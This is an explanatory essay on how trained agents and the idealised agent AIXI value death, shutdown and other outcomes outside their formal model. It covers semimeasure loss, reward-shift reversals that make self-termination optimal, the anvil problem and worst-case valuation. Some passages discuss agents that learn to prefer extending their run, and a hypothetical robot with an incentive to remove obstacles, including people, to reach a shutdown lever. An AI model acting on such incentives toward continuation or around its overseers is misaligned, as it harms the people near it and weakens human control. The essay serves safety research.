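# How trained agents value outcomes that lie outside their formal state space

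## What a trained agent's model contains and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. Training takes place inside a formal model of the task, which lists situations, the actions available to the agent in each, and the rewards that follow. The model always omits some events that can happen to the agent. A robot's model may cover every position of its arm but not a power cut, and a game-playing agent's model does not include the deletion of the game. What value, if any, an agent places on such an event depends on which event is missing and on what "value" means.

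### The model and its numbers

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines it by five items: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

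The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), states in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that, for any state and action, the probabilities of the listed next states and rewards must sum to 1. Because the listed events use up the whole sum, an event with no state of its own gets zero probability rather than a small one.

Imagined as a simple example, a robot sorts parts in a workshop and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, is to keep sorting. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

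The value function V gives the expected return from a state, so V = 10 for the robot at its bench. A shorter way to calculate this is to set the value now equal to the next reward plus the discounted value one step later, V = 1 + 0.9V, and solve for V. A second function, Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy. If the robot can also idle for a step and earn nothing, Q is 10 for sorting and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for idling.

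The discount factor can also be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction has a fixed chance of ending at each step (Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). That chance is 1 minus the discount factor, or 10% for the robot. The robot's expected working life is therefore ten steps, and at 1 per step the expected total is again 10. Under this interpretation the model does include a possible end, but its probability is the same in every state and no action changes it. It therefore doesn't reflect the presence of the cable on the workshop floor, which the robot could avoid driving over.

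Many tasks have an end, such as a game finishing or a robot getting out of a maze. Each run of such a task is an episode, which ends in a terminal state. That state leads only to itself and gives no reward, so its value is zero by convention.

A model can include a breakdown if the designer thinks of it. Sutton and Barto's example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot that collects empty soda cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery, and each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat. Someone then has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery returns to high. The designer's table therefore gives a reward and a next state for a flat battery. It has no row for a cleaner unplugging the charging station, although the two events may be almost the same physically.

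### Three kinds of unrepresented outcome

An unrepresented outcome is an event that the training model has no state for, or that training never reached. This can happen in at least three quite different ways.

If the power fails or an operator deletes the simulated workshop, no further observation arrives, so a formula or network has no input from which to compute anything. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines an agent's death along these lines and shows that the definition is equivalent to a state with zero reward.

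In other cases the agent receives an observation that resembles nothing in training. If someone carries the sorting robot into a room with green walls, the network still processes the camera image and outputs an action and perhaps a value estimate. Researchers call such an image an out-of-distribution input. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of state. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, such as the robot's bench. Off-policy states are those it could reach but normally doesn't, such as the far corner of the workshop. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions in the training environment leads to, such as the green room. In practice it can be hard to tell whether an off-policy state is new to the agent, since it may have wandered through the far corner early in training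 without anyone noting it.

An agent's behaviour in a state it could not reach during training still depends on the states it did reach. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives the example of a background colour absent from training. An agent that has learned only from the states along its best route may have picked up an accidental link between a colour and the correct action, and may then act wrongly when the colour is new. Training in more of the reachable states makes such a link less likely to persist. The designer of the sorting robot therefore has some influence over how it behaves in the green room, even without having listed that room.

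In the remaining case, the robot is at its familiar bench and observes nothing strange, but when its policy selects "sort", a supervisor's override makes the arm idle instead. An ordinary MDP does not distinguish between the action the policy selects and the action the machine carries out. Langlois and Everitt extend the MDP with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the policy. The ordinary MDP is the special case in which that function copies the policy. The extension covers human overrides, damaged motors, and errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit smaller hardware. Learning algorithms differ in whether they ignore such replacements or take them into account.

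A single shutdown can have three parts. For example, a supervisor might take over a robot's motors, drive it to a storeroom it has never seen, and cut the power there. Anyone who asks how the robot values "being shut down" should probably say which part they mean, because the robot still has inputs to respond to during the first two parts but not after the power is cut.

### A pause and a permanent end

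A power cut may also be temporary. Suppose the sorting robot loses power just after step 40 and someone restores it a year later. The next step in its history is step 41. Time steps in an MDP need not stand for fixed intervals of real time, as Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, so the history doesn't include the year. The return still to come after step 40 remains 10. If nobody restores the power, that return is 0, even though the history up to the cut is the same in both cases.

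*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a doctoral thesis, examines whether an agent can learn about its own end. The agents in the thesis choose actions based on their whole history of observations and actions, and the mathematics assumes that the interaction never stops. For such an agent, a shutdown is only ever a suspension. Majeed compares it to a coma. A patient who wakes up can compare what they remember with what they now see and conclude that time has passed, and an agent that has been suspended often enough could likewise infer gaps in its experience. The agent can only make this inference if something changed while it was suspended. A robot can notice that the wall clock has jumped, but an agent in a simulated workshop cannot detect the gap if an operator freezes and resumes the whole simulation.

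An agent can't make this inference about its own permanent end, because its history never includes one. Designers could teach avoidance by sending a very low reward after each suspension, but Majeed warns that this could be expensive. It would also train the agent on events it came back from. Majeed sketches an alternative in which the environment sends a special observation at termination and repeats it forever, whatever the agent does. This would let the agent's model represent death, but it wouldn't tell the agent when death is likely. To predict that, the agent would need a prior belief about termination or an earlier visit to such a situation, and it is hard to see how ordinary experience would supply either.

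Whether a pause lowers the calculated value is also partly a modelling choice. Majeed allows for a default "no-action" during periods when the agent cannot act but the environment continues. If the robot's power stays off for ten of these steps on the model's clock, with no reward, the value at the start of the pause is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. The same physical pause gave a value of 10 when the clock was stopped.

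### What "the agent values X" can mean

So far "value" has meant the formal quantity V, but in arguments about trained agents, "the agent values X" is used to make at least three separate claims.

Saying that an agent values X can mean that the reward function gives X a number, which is a fact about the task rather than the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the common practical situation, in which a designer has preferences and supplies a learning signal to a separate agent meant to pursue them. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, likewise place the reward computation outside the agent, even when the circuit that performs it is inside the robot's body, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

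A learned value estimate can assign a number to an outcome outside the agent's formal state space. An agent with a small task can keep a table of average returns, with one entry for each state it has visited and none for anything else. For large tasks, designers replace the table with a function, usually a neural network, that has fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. The function returns a number for any input of the right format, so one that takes images will return a number for a photograph of a green room even if the photograph matches no state in the task.

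The third claim is that the agent's choices favour X or avoid it.

An agent's reward function, value estimates and behaviour can conflict without any error in arithmetic. Suppose the sorting robot is at the open door of the green room. Its reward function has no entry for the room, which is different from an entry of zero. Given the view through the door, its value network outputs 14, well above the 10 for the bench, but its policy turns the robot round at the doorway every time.

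The numbers in that example are invented, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Each agent had a learned policy, called the "actor", and a learned value estimator, called the "critic", which guided the actor's training. Across 950 test images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic still gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in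 which it got that far.

The reward function rewarded the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the agent behaved as if it preferred going right. That preference is an interpretation. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might fit the same behaviour, although their permeable wall test is evidence against the idea that the wall itself was the actor's goal. The critic and the actor can differ because the critic is used to guide training, and the actor chooses without it afterwards. Inferring an agent's "values" from its critic is therefore risky even on fairly familiar inputs.

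Some agents have no critic. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that score well, use only the total reward each variant collects, as Langlois and Everitt note. A sorting robot trained this way would contain a policy but no estimate of V. Only its choices could show how it values something its reward function omits, and only if it faces a choice that affects that thing.

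*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. The paper's measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes) than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to the left or right. It scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. This last score is the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for a single two-way choice. The paper proves that the score is also 0 whenever the system's decisions have no causal influence on what the utility depends on.

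If the workshop's power fails with a 1% chance per step whatever the robot does, its behaviour can't show whether it minds or welcomes the failure. If the robot has a lever that cuts the power, its behaviour can provide evidence, but one pull provides little, because it fits the hypothesis of a goal at most twice as well as it fits a coin flip. A mouse that always ran from the cheese would also score 0.69, so the score has to be read together with the direction of the behaviour. A robot trained without a lever has never seen one, so what it does with the lever may reflect its response to an unfamiliar object more than any attitude to power cuts.

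*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the choice is part of the training game. An agent collects coins in a game of limited length and can press a button to extend it. Standard reinforcement learning agents often learn to press the button, because the extra time lets them collect both available coins. Their choices favour a later end, but this could be only because it lets them collect another coin. Testing whether they favour the extra time for itself would require a version of the game in which it yields no more coins.

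## Death as the end of input and its implicit value of zero

Once the sorting robot loses power, it has no input from which to compute a value. But before it pulls a lever that cuts the power, it still has input, and any rule that ranks its actions by expected return must assign a value to pulling the lever. The most thorough mathematical work on that value concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

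### AIXI and the probability that goes missing

AIXI starts without the list of states that the designer of an MDP specifies in advance. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest description. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that gave the percept a high probability. It then takes the action with the highest expected return under the weighted mixture, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

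No computer can complete this calculation, so theorists use AIXI only as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

AIXI's predictions come from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, and, oddly, their probabilities may not sum to 1. This stems from a limit on computable prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this limit by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that some program predicts the next bit of any sequence and eventually gets every computable sequence right. We can use that program to build a new sequence by running it at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one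 half. The new sequence is computable, but the program never settles on the right answers for it, so no computable predictor can be universal.

Solomonoff's approach avoids this problem by admitting any predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only ever rise. Such a program may at some point stop producing output, even if it keeps running forever. Nobody can simply remove these programs because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs define complete probability distributions.

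One of these programs might predict what happens when the robot sorts its next part by giving 0.7 to the part landing in the tray and 0.2 to the part falling on the floor, and then print nothing more. These probabilities sum to 0.9. An assignment in which the probabilities of all continuations may sum to less than 1 is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss at that step. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the loss is L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), where the sum runs over all percepts.

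### Death as missing probability and death as a state

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, interprets the loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step, meaning that it receives no further percepts. This definition is general because any schedule of death probabilities corresponds to some semimeasure.

The missing probability need not be interpreted as a chance of death. In AIXI's mixture, it comes from programs that stop producing output, which have no obvious connection with the agent losing power. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

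A designer could also represent death explicitly, as a state that the agent can never leave and that keeps sending the same "death percept", much like the repeated observation in Majeed's sketch. The designer must then choose the reward for that percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that if the reward is 0, each policy has exactly the same value as it does when death is represented by missing probability.

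The proof adds a death percept to an environment with some semimeasure loss. This percept has exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities now sum to 1. It has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it has appeared. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the percepts that lead to it. The ordinary percepts keep their old probabilities, so their terms stay the same. The new terms all contain a reward of 0, so the policy's value does not change.

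Suppose the robot has a 1% chance at each step of receiving no percept. Then V = 0.99 × (1 + 0.9V), so V is about 9.08, compared with 10 for a robot that cannot die. A death state with a reward of 0 gives the same equation. If the death state instead gave a reward of −5 per step, entering it would be worth −5/(1 − 0.9) = −50, and V would drop to about 4.5.

The theorem shows that a formula that omits death is arithmetically equivalent to one that includes death and assigns it a value of 0. It therefore leaves open what value death should have. An agent can behave as if death were worth 0 even though, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter point out, nothing in the model explicitly represents that value.

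### How a change of reward scale reverses the choice

Two theorems in the same paper follow from this value of zero. They concern an agent that knows its true environment, so the effect of that value can't be confused with the effect of a false belief. If the environment is certain to send nothing after an action, every future percept has probability 0. Every term in the sum is therefore 0, and so is the value of the action.

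An action that is certain to kill the agent has a value of 0. If no reward is ever negative and at least one available action has a value other than 0, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that might leave the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes the fatal action at the first opportunity.

Subtracting 2 from every reward can move the sorting robot from the first case to the second, although the change looks harmless. Sorting then pays −1 instead of 1, and idling pays −2 instead of 0. If the interaction never ends, every policy loses 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Sorting falls from 10 to −10, and idling for one step before sorting falls from 9 to −11. The gap is still 1, so the robot still sorts. But a robot that pulls the lever collects no further rewards for the change to reduce.

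| Action | Original rewards | 2 subtracted from every reward | 2 subtracted, and the death state also pays −2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Idle for one step, then sort | 9 | −11 | −11 |
| Cut the power | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Cutting the power, previously the worst of the three options, is now the best. The original order returns in the last column because the subtraction there continues after death.

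A positive affine transformation multiplies every reward by a positive number and adds a constant. In a model where the interaction never ends, this doesn't change the ranking of policies. When the agent can die, the multiplication still doesn't change the ranking, because the value of death stays at 0. Adding the constant can change it, because the agent receives the constant at every step it survives, which adds up to more over a long life than a short one.

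The reversal occurs in any model where some histories can end early and the end has a fixed value of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter trace it to the use of semimeasures, but an ordinary MDP with a terminal state also meets these conditions, and the code used to train agents often sets the value of the end to 0 as well.

The theorem about avoiding death covers only certain death, and an agent with non-negative rewards may still accept a large risk. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the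 risky action gave a reward of 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept a 50% chance of death at every step. By dying, the agent loses only the return it would otherwise have collected, and a large enough reward can outweigh that loss.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest that the reversal could serve as a safety device. A "tripwire" shuts a system down when it crosses a set limit, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way around any limit its designers specify. An agent with only negative rewards would not need such a limit, because it would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became able to, instead of continuing to improve itself towards superintelligence. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

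The timing also looks like a weakness, because an agent could gain the skill to end its own operation before or after it gains the skill that would make it dangerous. If the lever is easy to reach, the robot pulls it on the first day and never sorts anything, but if it is hard to reach, the robot has a reason to remove any obstacles, which could include people. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows which actions are fatal, whereas AIXI has to estimate this.

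### A value of zero and a probability of zero

An MDP gives an unlisted power cut a probability of 0, so the robot would behave the same even if the designer assigned the power cut a value of minus a million. In a semimeasure with a loss of 1%, the power cut has a value of 0 but a probability of 0.01, so it does affect the robot's choices. Seeing an agent walk into danger once therefore doesn't show whether it expects nothing to happen or expects the worst and finds that outcome acceptable.

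AIXI always assigns death a value of 0, but its estimated probability of death changes with experience. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two hypotheses about the workshop. Both predict the same observations for a robot that is still running, but under one of them each step carries a 1% chance of a fatal power cut. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 steps the odds are 0.37 to 1. After 500 they are about 1 to 150, and the estimated chance of dying at the next step has fallen from an initial 0.5% to less than 0.01%, even if the risky hypothesis is true and the actual chance is still 1%.

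Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove this in general. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart, made by rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. As long as AIXI survives, its weight on the true, risky environment never rises relative to its weight on the safe one, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a step that could have been fatal. Only AIXI's own death could favour the risky hypothesis, and AIXI learns nothing from that. Its estimated probability of death along the path it actually follows tends to 0, and does so faster in more dangerous environments.

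They call the result counterintuitive, but the updating is not a mistake. If half of all workshops were safe, about 150 out of every 151 robots still running after 500 steps would be in safe ones. In a risky workshop, fewer than one robot in a hundred lasts that long, and that rare survivor is the one whose estimate is badly wrong. With a constant risk of 1% per step, a robot is certain to die eventually, so the limit in the theorem describes a history with probability 0. The practical concern is a finite life, in which a robot that has driven over a frayed cable 500 times without harm will treat the cable as almost harmless, even though it would lose a return of 10 by dying.

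Martin, Everitt and Hutter describe an environment with a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping, is always fatal. AIXI with non-negative rewards never jumps if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. Because it never jumps, that hypothesis and an otherwise identical one in which jumping is safe predict the same percepts, so experience never changes their relative weights. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will not die while still giving a substantial probability to dying if it jumped.

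Such a belief can also last forever even if it is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that strongly favours an environment which gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy yields enough reward, AIXI follows it forever, even when a better one is available. Because an endless reward of 0 has the same value as death, the agent acts just as it would if any departure were fatal. One remedy is to make the agent explore, for instance by occasionally acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current weights. This would expose a false belief about a cliff, but it could also take the robot over a real cliff.

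When rewards are negative, the agent instead favors untried actions that it suspects are fatal. Suppose the robot's continued operation is worth −10, and it believes that some untried action has a probability p of being fatal and otherwise has no effect. The action is worth −10 × (1 − p), which is higher than −10 for any p above 0. The robot would keep testing suspected cliffs until one turned out to be real. The self-termination proposal may therefore not need an agent that knows in advance which actions are fatal, but it would need one that can try them without doing much harm to anyone else.

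### The anvil problem

Critics have long complained that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, predicted that it would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem*). AIXI's definition assumes that it will go on choosing the best action at every step up to its planning horizon, and doesn't mention a computer that an anvil could crush. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without ever supposing that the game is simulating the player.

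In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) develops the complaint as a dialogue with an imaginary defender, who suggests that a supervisor could train AIXI by lowering its reward a little each time it approaches a hazard. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what the supervisor punishes, which includes only the dangers the supervisor recognises. AIXI might also learn that the punishments come from someone pressing a button, and explore the cliff edge when nobody is there. It might still expect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, because small punishments have always ended before.

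The defender then suggests adding programs that halt, so that the end of the program can represent the end of the agent. Bensinger objects that halting takes an extra instruction, so a halting program is longer and has a lower starting weight than one that makes the same predictions up to now and continues. AIXI's input has never stopped. Bensinger compares expecting it to stop after an anvil falls to having a terrible morning with the toaster and concluding that the next attempt at toast will end the universe.

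The complaint is too strong as a claim about what the mathematics permits. In a later comment on Bensinger's essay, Cole Wyeth pointed out that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, without needing a special symbol for death, because some programs run forever without further output. The equivalence theorem also means that AIXI doesn't need to represent its death as death. A hypothesis in which the anvil falls and every later reward is 0 gives the action the same value as one in which the history ends. A real robot's designers might produce these zero rewards by accident if a dead reward wire happens to read as 0.

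Bensinger's argument about starting weights still holds against this reply, because a program that stops sending percepts at the right moment must contain the condition for doing so. How much length this adds is disputed. The commenter Cyan argued that the longer program is the one in which AIXI's experience continues. If a program simulates the whole workshop, including the computer that runs the robot, it needs an exception for that computer to keep sending percepts after the anvil has flattened it. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every one of AIXI's programs must single out that computer anyway, since each has to predict what it receives. Neither side has calculated the two lengths, and which program is longer could depend on the programming language used to define length.

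The disagreement matters because AIXI places no value on experiments in themselves and drops the anvil only if doing so raises its expected return. Let p be its probability that the anvil is fatal, and suppose that otherwise the experiment raises the robot's return from 10 to 10 + b. The experiment's expected return is (1 − p)(10 + b), so AIXI tries it only if b exceeds 10p/(1 − p). This threshold is about 0.1 if p is 1%, and about 0.00001 if p is one in a million. Yudkowsky's prediction requires both a very small p and some reason to expect a bonus, and the definition of AIXI guarantees neither.

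Experience might raise p without killing the agent. itaibn0 imagined an AIXI that runs on several linked machines in different places. If someone destroys one machine, the agent stops receiving data from that site and can no longer act there, and it could infer that the same would happen at the others. *Anvil Problem* mentions another proposal, to redefine how AIXI acts after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Engineers could then tamper harmlessly with its hardware, and it could learn that physical events sometimes change what its body does. Both proposals rely on the agent generalizing from partial damage to total destruction, and no theorem guarantees that it would.

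### When the agent models its own actions

The complaint also contains a more general claim, which is harder to answer. AIXI's hypotheses are all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no such program can reproduce AIXI itself. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, an environment that contains another AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, so guarantees that assume the true environment is among them do not apply. AIXI can consider a world in which its input stops, but it has no exact hypothesis about a world that is running AIXI.

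An obvious repair is to let a single program generate the whole history, both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this variant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* and call it joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts the environment's percepts. Joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence about which program is running, so they change the weight it gives each program. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this variant fails.

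Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture in a very simple environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture gives the correct infinite sequence of rewards a probability that stays above some fixed positive number, whatever the actions are. For the joint mixture, they show that the corresponding probability falls to 0 along some sequence of actions, so the model never reliably learns that the reward will copy the action.

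The proof relies on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program can compute. An agent in use would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, and their paper contains no theorem about death or anvils.

Wyeth and Hutter repair the joint model by rescaling its predictions at every step so that they sum to 1. The rescaled model learns the copying environment and every other deterministic environment in which the history doesn't end, even when the actions are adversarial. Since rescaling is enough, the original model's failure must come from the missing probability, which keeps returning at some steps instead of dying away, and not from predicting the wrong digit. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI can continue to assign probability to its own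 death in a safe environment, whereas ordinary AIXI grows more confident that it will survive. Rescaling fixes this by removing the missing probability, but that also removes the model's implicit way of representing death. A designer who wanted the rescaled agent to take account of death would have to add a death state and choose its reward.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, expect the original failure to occur for some universal semimeasures but not for others. They also show that the rescaled predictor's errors on copied digits tend to 0 but can shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. An agent could then be nearly sure at every step that the pattern will hold at the next one, and still assign probability 0 to its holding forever.

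In one example, two people estimate whether the sun will one day fail to rise. One sees only the record of sunrises and some random data. The other also receives a daily message from a black box with no known connection to the sun. Both become confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the second may come to expect that it will eventually fail to rise. The messages that cause this are incomputable, and any computable random process generates them with probability 0. When a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, the predictor's total error is at most about 0.69k plus a constant. In that case, a predictor that becomes confident about the next step also becomes confident about the whole future.

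Meulemans and colleagues give a different reason to doubt joint AIXI, which doesn't depend on an adversary. Joint AIXI's own policy is probably too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe, so the history it produces may lie outside the set of histories it considers possible. Their alternative builds on earlier work and uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle allows agents to appear inside one another's hypotheses without contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter also regard this as an excellent approach, although it still assumes unlimited computation. An agent built this way could in principle have a hypothesis in which a falling anvil stops the program that chooses its actions, but the value it assigned to that outcome would still depend on where its designers had set the zero of the reward scale.

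## Missing probability read as ignorance instead of death

Suppose ten equally weighted programs predict what will happen when the sorting robot handles its next part. Seven predict that the part lands in the tray, two predict that it lands on the floor, and the tenth has stopped producing output. The mixture gives 0.7 to the tray and 0.2 to the floor, so 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter would interpret the 0.1 as the chance that the robot dies. But the tenth program might be a delivery schedule that runs out on Friday. The missing 0.1 would then mean only that the program makes no prediction for Saturday, which is no reason to think the workshop will be gone by then.

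In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter work out what follows if the missing probability stands for ignorance. Taken literally, each of AIXI's programs is an account of how the world might produce the agent's percepts, so a program that stops describes a world in which the percepts stop. One can also treat the mixture as a practical way of combining predictions, without assuming that any of the programs is true. In that case, a program that stops simply makes no further predictions.

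No strong argument links the missing probability to death, and there are reasons to expect a mismatch between them. A short program can stop after any history that is easy to describe, such as exactly a million steps, whether or not anything is threatening the hardware. Conversely, AIXI can predict that an anvil will crush its hardware and still expect percepts with a reward of 0 afterwards.

Sterkenburg objects to the death reading for a different reason. The claim that Solomonoff's method is universal rests on the idea that one can encode any prediction problem as a sequence of bits. If so, one could encode the end of the world in the sequence too, and wouldn't need missing probability to represent it. Sterkenburg regards the missing probability as mainly a formal necessity. On that view, the mathematics doesn't give much support to the ignorance reading either.

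### The distributions compatible with a semimeasure

A complete probability distribution p is compatible with a semimeasure ν if it gives every event A at least as much probability as ν does, so that p(A) ≥ ν(A). For the robot's next part, the tray can have any probability from 0.7 to 0.8, and the floor has the rest. Over longer histories, the probability missing after some point can be divided in any proportions among the infinite continuations from that point.

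A credal set is a closed and convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single precise distribution can capture. The paper's infra-Bayesian agents use a related structure that adds an offset to the probabilities.

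With a set of distributions, an action has a range of expected rewards. If the tray gives a reward of 1 and the floor gives 0, the robot's expected reward is between 0.7 and 0.8. To choose between actions, the agent needs a rule for turning each range into one number. The rule that Wyeth and Hutter study uses the lower end, so the agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

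### The Choquet integral as a worst case

The Choquet integral, which takes its name from the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives the lower end directly. For a return R that is never negative, it adds up the probability of reaching each possible threshold b:

∮ R dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(R ≥ b) db

For a complete distribution, this is the ordinary expected value. Now suppose some probability is missing, and the tray gives a reward of 2 and the floor a reward of 1. The reward is always at least 1, and the semimeasure assigns probability 1 to the event that covers all possibilities, even though the probabilities of that event's parts sum to only 0.9. Thresholds up to 1 therefore contribute 1. Only the tray exceeds thresholds between 1 and 2, and it has probability 0.7, so they contribute 0.7. The total is 1.7.

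The least favourable compatible distribution gives the same answer, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, because it assigns the missing 0.1 to the lowest value, 1. A theorem by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler guarantees this match for the semimeasures that Wyeth and Hutter use. Reading the missing 0.1 as death gives it a value of 0, so the total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

If the tray pays 1 and the floor pays 0, however, both calculations give 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted return equals AIXI's ordinary value function whenever no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. If some probability goes missing after step 40, for example, the ordinary value function counts the rewards up to step 40 and nothing later. The worst continuation pays 0 at every later step, so its total is the same.

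Under these conditions, an agent that expects to die makes the same choices as one that expects to go on living with the worst possible rewards, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

### Normalisation

Another way to handle the gap is Solomonoff's normalisation, the same rescaling that repaired joint AIXI:

ν_norm(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / Σ ν(e′ | h, a)

The sum runs over all percepts e′. In the robot's case, this excludes the program that has stopped and uses only the other nine, so the tray gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and the floor gets about 0.22. The result is a single member of the compatible set, which the agent can use to calculate ordinary expected values.

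Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, call this the most attractive normalisation but not the only one. Splitting the missing 0.1 equally, for example, would give 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter also see no canonical choice.

Some mathematical evidence favours rescaling. Lattimore and colleagues found the same contrast as in joint AIXI's copying environment, and proved that the normalised predictor also learns any other computable pattern that covers only part of a sequence. The proof shows that programs predicting the wrong bit lose almost all their weight relative to programs that match the actual sequence, so the unnormalised predictor's failure again comes from the missing probability. This supports treating the gap as unallocated probability rather than a real chance that the sequence ends. However, the theorem covers only infinite sequences,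 so it doesn't show how to predict one that might actually stop.

Rescaling looks much worse when an action really is dangerous. Suppose the robot's programs assign probability 0.999999 to receiving no further percepts after it pulls the lever. The remaining 0.000001 goes to an odd hypothesis in which the lever doubles the robot's reward forever. Rescaling in effect conditions on the robot's survival, which raises that hypothesis's probability to 1. Pulling the lever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 10 for sorting, so the robot pulls it.

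If no program predicts any percept after the lever, the formula divides 0 by 0. Meulemans and colleagues then allow an arbitrary choice, such as equal probabilities for all symbols. This can't happen with AIXI's universal mixture, which gives every finite sequence of percepts a nonzero probability, but it could happen with a simpler model.

### The perilous environment under each rule

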